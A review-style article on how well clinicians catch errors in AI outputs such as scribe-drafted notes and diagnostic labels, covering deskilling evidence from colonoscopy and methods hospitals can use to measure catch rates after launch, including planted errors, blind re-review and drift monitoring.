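In Seoul, where the AI drafts were better than the notes physicians wrote by themselves, editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. In Kyoto, where the drafts were worse than physicians' own notes, editing improved them considerably. This is consistent with the fact that a good draft has fewer errors to fix and more correct text that editing can make worse.

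The time physicians spend editing may also affect which errors they catch. The Seoul physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a note, less than half the time they took to write one. Thirty-two seconds isn't long enough to check many statements against a record. The published estimates for Kyoto imply about six and a half minutes for each edited summary, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the Kyoto documents were longer and the physicians there were seeing the patients' records for the first time.

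The fall in correctness in Seoul is uncertain. It was only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and the raters agreed poorly about correctness. They also saw each unedited draft six times, once with each physician's notes, and may have begun to recognise it. When Song and colleagues used only each rater's first look at a case, the edited notes and the drafts clearly differed only in conciseness. That analysis had a sixth of the data, so it could easily have missed a small decline in correctness. The Kyoto ratings have a different weakness, because a single specialist rated all the documents for each case.

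The physicians' wording stayed close to the draft. On a standard measure of overlap, where 1 means identical text, the edited Seoul notes scored 0.83 against the AI's draft and 0.69 against the notes the same physicians had written earlier. For one of the six physicians, the edited notes were about as close to the earlier notes as to the draft.

Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for errors and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. The researchers compared the omissions with the physicians' manual notes rather than their edited ones, so they didn't measure how often physicians restored the missing items. In 21 of 36 manual notes, the physician had left out the same item as the AI. Song and colleagues think this shows that the items mattered little.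 It also suggests that physicians editing a draft won't reliably add items they would have left out of their own notes.

### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

Fox and colleagues' audit is the most detailed recent account of errors in AI scribes' notes before anyone edits them. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products, producing 565 notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and two further AI reviewers tried to refute each important one against the transcript. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. The products had no access to patient records. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%. An independent clinician checked 12 of the errors and agreed with all of them.

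Many errors involved allergies and medicines. In one consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted the statement. A doctor might miss that error even if she remembered mentioning the treatment.

The error rate depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. Fox and colleagues found errors in 28% to 97% of a sample of notes, depending on the standard they applied. Differences in standards may help explain why omissions made up 23% of the errors in their audit but 54% to 86% in earlier ones. Notes written by people also have errors under a strict standard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

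Most evidence from live use comes from clinicians' own reports. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the rated notes. But physicians can report only the omissions they notice. If they noticed omissions in only half of the notes that had them, the true rate would be 36%.

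The largest trial, by Lukac and colleagues, compared two AI scribes with usual documentation. According to Xi's (2026) summary, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, some measures of burnout improved, but the scribes continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. Fox and colleagues point out that the trial's information about errors came from a survey of physicians, not an audit of the notes.

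In a scribe vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the AI's notes, while clinicians judging without its help flagged them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged harmless wording.

Human review can remove most errors of some kinds. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to produce misheard words, which are often obvious on the page, so this result may not apply to errors in an LLM's fluent sentences or to facts it leaves out.

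Listing the facts first can make omissions easier to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this on AI checkers. Checkers that were simply asked to find problems in a note did little better than chance at telling a note with an omission from the complete version. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

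A scribe could show the clinician a similar list, so that she could answer yes-or-no questions instead of wondering what might be missing. But the list would have gaps too, and she might stop looking for anything that wasn't on it, as the students did when prescribing software raised no alert.

### Why the amount of editing doesn't measure the catch rate

Software can easily record how much of an AI draft a clinician changes, but this is an unreliable measure of how many AI errors they catch, because many edits don't correct one. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 notes drafted by an AI scribe made by Abridge, where several of them work. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information the clinician had added that the model had never received. Adding such information, which might be a recent test result or an unrecorded conversation,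 improves the note but doesn't correct an AI error.

Clinicians also shorten text, change how certain a diagnosis sounds and adapt drafts to local habits. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) found that when nine eye doctors answered questions about cataract surgery, one of their main edits was adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Clinicians also edit for legal and financial reasons. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that those whose notes face more scrutiny over billing and liability put more effort into correcting and rewriting them.

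Counting only edits to clinical facts would help, but not all of those edits correct errors. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which covered 200 consultations, clinicians edited orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%) much more often than language style (7.2%). Some of these edits fixed factual mistakes, while others added specialist detail or turned a patient's words into medical terms.

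Even a perfect count of corrections would leave out the errors that clinicians missed. In this hypothetical example, two doctors each review 100 drafts:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 40 | 40 |
| Drafts edited | 90 | 30 |
| Errors corrected | 10 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 25% | 60% |

Doctor A edits three times as many drafts but catches fewer than half as many errors. In the paediatric trial, clinicians similarly edited 83% of the drafts but corrected only 27% of the wrong abbreviations.

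Changes in editing over time are just as hard to interpret. If doctors edit less this year than last year, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading them closely. Edits can also introduce errors, as happened when the eye doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study told the AI what to change, which they found less work than changing the text themselves.

To calculate a catch rate, a hospital has to know how many errors were in the drafts before anyone edited them. It can plant the errors itself, or have someone compare each draft with both the source and the signed document.

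## Whether checking holds up over time and how to test it

Most experiments on clinician review last an hour or two, but a hospital may use the same software for years. In that time, clinicians see what happens to many of their patients, which should help them learn where the software goes wrong, but they may also get out of practice at working without it.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians notice that an AI is wrong when their own patients' recoveries contradict it. In two experiments, physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug still in development and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

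The patients' labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

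| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. If those patients had received it, six or seven more of them would have recovered.

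Those decisions also made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 14 of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. But the difference in recoveries can't fully explain the ratings, because in the second experiment the two groups recovered equally often whatever the physician did, and the ratings still differed by 20 points. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it more highly, perhaps because they had seen more people take it and get better.

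Sixty patients provide little evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, too few to rule out a real difference of 20 points between the groups. A physician who trusted the AI at the start therefore had some reason to keep trusting it. In the second experiment, it was easier to see that the drug was useless, because the average physician left about 25 patients untreated and about 18 of them would have recovered anyway.

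Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible with an unfamiliar disease and no patient histories. They didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI, and physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform. They relied on participants' word that they were doctors, although they asked them again during the study.

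The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a person. In the researchers' earlier version, members of the public made the same mistakes when the labels weren't attributed to an AI, so any official-looking classification may have this effect. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI didn't clearly predict how far they followed the labels, so a hospital has little reason to think that choosing sceptical reviewers would solve the problem.

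Few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that their AI was failing, and these physicians missed faulty labels even though they saw the outcome after every decision. Clinicians rarely get feedback that fast. A radiologist who clears a mammogram that shows a cancer may learn of the mistake two years later or never.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw boxes around suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

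Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres began using it for other patients. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these colonoscopies in which the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If adenomas were equally common in both periods, then after AI was introduced the endoscopists found none in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

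The study's main weakness is that it was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have lowered the rate. For example, a heavier workload would have left less time for each examination, and patients referred for different reasons would have had different numbers of adenomas to find.

The mix of patients can greatly affect how often doctors find polyps. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports Norwegian data in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, a clinic's overall rate would fall by six percentage points if 15% of its patients came from the second group instead of the first, even if no one's skill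 changed. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have recorded them.

Pedersen and colleagues ran their own trial to see whether endoscopists lost skill after using AI. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

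| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group did clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the trial's estimate is compatible with a final detection rate of about 23% to 31%, so it only just rules out a fall as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. Three of these six doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, and the other three found them more often.

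The two results may both be right. The doctors in the Budzyń study were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software's boxes might search less actively on a day without them. Even if the loss is temporary, doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI would never get the break that restores their skill.

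Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors relied on the AI too little to lose skill. Their detection rate didn't rise when they used it. The trial also counted only larger polyps, so it wouldn't have shown whether doctors had become worse at spotting growths under 5 mm.

An unchanged rate is harder to interpret for less experienced doctors. They had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase than in the first, but their rate had hardly changed once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. Without AI, they might have improved or stayed level. The trial can't show which, because it had no group that worked through the same period without AI.

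Two other studies suggest that doctors do not lose skill, but both are weak. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for about three years after a centre introduced the software and found that their detection without it did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over that period could hide a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six endoscopists and reported that those who had trained with AI later had better results. Six people are very few for such a comparison, given that individual doctors' starting rates in the Norwegian trial ranged from 12% to 46%.

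None of these studies measured a catch rate. To catch a polyp that the software has missed, the doctor has to find it while the software is drawing boxes elsewhere. That takes the same skill as an examination without AI, but also the habit of searching the parts of the picture that have no box, which a doctor could lose even if the skill remained.

### What hospitals set up after launch

A hospital will notice a decline only if someone keeps looking for one. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. The review can't quite establish that, because a hospital might have a monitoring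 committee that its published study doesn't mention.

Published guidance may be partly responsible. Evans (2026) points out that the many guidelines and frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software don't fully cover the involvement of health professionals. Evans cites an earlier review, which found that guidance on medical AI included very little about engaging the people who use the software or are affected by it.

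Plans for monitoring can also be incomplete at launch. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a study for Britain's National Health Service, applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two AI deployments. When the software went live or its pilot began, the items on data governance and purchasing were more complete than those on staff readiness, local validation, monitoring and rules for stopping. It was also often unclear whom clinicians should turn to when they disagreed with the AI.

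*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes continuous monitoring of an AI assistant inside a hospital's electronic records. The assistant's developers combine controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring, and they know of no earlier system that combined all three. They also cite a plan for monitoring AI scribes across 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits, which tracked documentation time and burnout but not the accuracy of the notes.

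### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to insert known errors and count how many of them clinicians correct. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the threat was fake. The airport can then calculate each screener's detection rate without waiting for real threats.

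Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe have already used this kind of test in medicine, slipping 100 mammograms into one American hospital's ordinary screening work. A hospital testing how well its clinicians check AI would add wrong outputs instead, such as a "normal" label on an old scan with a known cancer, or a draft letter with the wrong dose. The most realistic errors are ones the same software has made before, since an invented error may be much easier or harder to spot than a real one.

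Suppose clinicians catch 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%. With so few errors, the true catch rate could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, this gives 0.766 ± 0.139, or about 63% to 90%. So the clinicians may be missing anywhere from about one error in ten to more than one in three. If they caught 240 of 300 errors, the interval would shrink to between 75% and 84%.

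Thirty errors are also too few to show a decline reliably. If the same clinicians caught 18 of 30 a year later, their rate would have dropped from 80% to 60%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. To have a four in five chance of detecting such a drop, the hospital would need about 80 planted errors in each test. If it planted one error in every 200 outputs, each test would require about 16,000 outputs.

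Planting errors more often would speed up the test but distort its results. Clinicians who often see errors will start looking for them, so the hospital will measure how well they check a worse AI than the one it has. They may also reject more of the AI's output, including output that is correct. In one experiment on simulated breast screening, fake targets nearly tripled false alarms. The hospital therefore has to count wrongful overrides over the same period.

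The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches a patient. The software has to hold each altered output until the clinician signs it, then reveal the error and restore the correct version before anyone can act on the false one. Even so, a doctor might read the false result and phone the patient before signing. Planted errors are therefore unsuitable for outputs that clinicians act on immediately, such as a sepsis alert or an overlay that shows a surgeon where to cut. Hospitals can test those in simulation, although clinicians may be more careful there than on an ordinary shift.

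Planted errors also deceive staff and take up their time. A hospital can tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, without saying when, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Staff who fear punishment for a miss have a reason to work out which cases are fake.

### Comparing the AI's output with the signed record

A hospital that keeps both the AI's original output and the clinician's final decision can look for errors without deliberately adding any. Someone then has to find out which decisions were correct, including those where the clinician left the AI's output unchanged.

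Suppose software answers one yes-or-no question in each of 2,000 cases. Clinicians change 200 of its answers and accept 1,800. The hospital investigates a random 100 of the changed answers and 300 of the accepted ones:

| | Changed answers | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 1,800 |
| Investigated | 100 | 300 |
| AI was wrong | 60 | 6 |
| Estimated AI errors in the whole group | 120 | 36 |

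The estimated catch rate is 120 out of 156, or 77%. The other 40 changed answers in the sample were wrongful overrides, which suggests about 80 in total, or 4% of the AI's correct answers.

The catch rate is uncertain mainly because the check of 300 accepted answers found only six missed errors. The true rate of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 4.3%, which would mean between 17 and 77 among all the accepted answers. That uncertainty alone puts the catch rate anywhere from 61% to 88%. To narrow the range, the hospital would have to check many more accepted answers, nearly all of which would be correct. Investigating more of the changed answers would hardly help.

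This method puts no patient at risk and uses real errors. Its main drawback is the time experts need to establish the truth, which is far longer for drafted documents than for yes-or-no answers. The hospital must also keep every raw output, which some clinicians will resist if they think a lawyer could use those records against them.

### Blind re-review of random cases

Price's audit proposal needs expert reviewers who can't see the AI's answer, because seeing it may sway them. In a blind re-review, the expert sees neither the AI's output nor the first clinician's decision.

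Blinding makes the answer more trustworthy, but errors are rare in randomly chosen cases. If the AI is wrong in 2% of them, 1,000 re-readings will find about 20 AI errors. If clinicians had caught 16 of those, the estimated catch rate would again be 80%, with an interval of 58% to 92%. That interval is wider than 30 planted errors would give, even though it requires 1,000 expert readings. However, the hospital also learns the AI's real error rate, which it can't learn from planted errors.

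A second reader also makes mistakes and will overlook some of the same difficult cancers as the first clinician and the AI, so some missed errors will go uncounted. Treating every disagreement as a missed error would make the count too high. Using pairs of readers or following up the patients reduces both problems but costs more.

Re-review also obliges the hospital to contact the patient if the second reader finds a cancer that everyone missed. The hospital therefore needs to re-read cases within days, while treatment can still make a difference. If it removed names from the files for privacy, it couldn't contact those patients unless someone kept a key linking the files to them.

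### Monitoring for drift

Software can gradually become less accurate even if nobody modifies it, which is usually called drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes this to changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems and data from other computers. A central team can watch for drift across thousands of cases, which no single doctor can do.

Such a team can begin before launch. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* describes silent deployment, in which the software runs on live records but clinicians can't see its output, much like the shadow mode at Penda Health. This shows how often the AI is wrong locally and how often clinicians working without it are right in those same cases. The second figure is a baseline for later tests. Silent deployment raises an ethical problem when the software detects a danger that clinicians have missed,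 so the hospital has to decide beforehand when someone will step in.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking override rates, false positives and patient outcomes after launch, with separate results for different groups of patients and types of equipment, because software can stay accurate overall while failing at one hospital. If 20 equally busy hospitals each had an error rate of 5%, a rise to 15% at one would lift the average only to 5.5%. But results for small groups of patients take a long time to become reliable, and collecting them means holding more sensitive data about each person.

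There is little tested guidance on how to do any of this. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it offered limited advice on what to measure. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists unanswered questions, including which measurements should trigger action and how to measure over-reliance and loss of skill.

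Monitoring the software doesn't show how well people are checking it. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* treats growing agreement between automated and human evaluation as a sign that oversight is working. That may be true if the software has improved in response to reviewers' findings, but agreement also grows when reviewers stop objecting.

The override rate has the same problem. In this hypothetical hospital, the AI gets worse while clinicians become less watchful:

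| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs that are wrong | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs that clinicians correct | 60% | 30% |
| Correct outputs that clinicians override | 3% | 3% |
| All outputs that clinicians override | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Outputs with an AI error that gets through | 2% | 7% |

A central team that watched only the override rate would see almost no change, even though clinicians were missing more than three times as many errors. Planted errors would reveal the fall in clinicians' catch rate, and blind re-review would reveal the rise in the AI's error rate.
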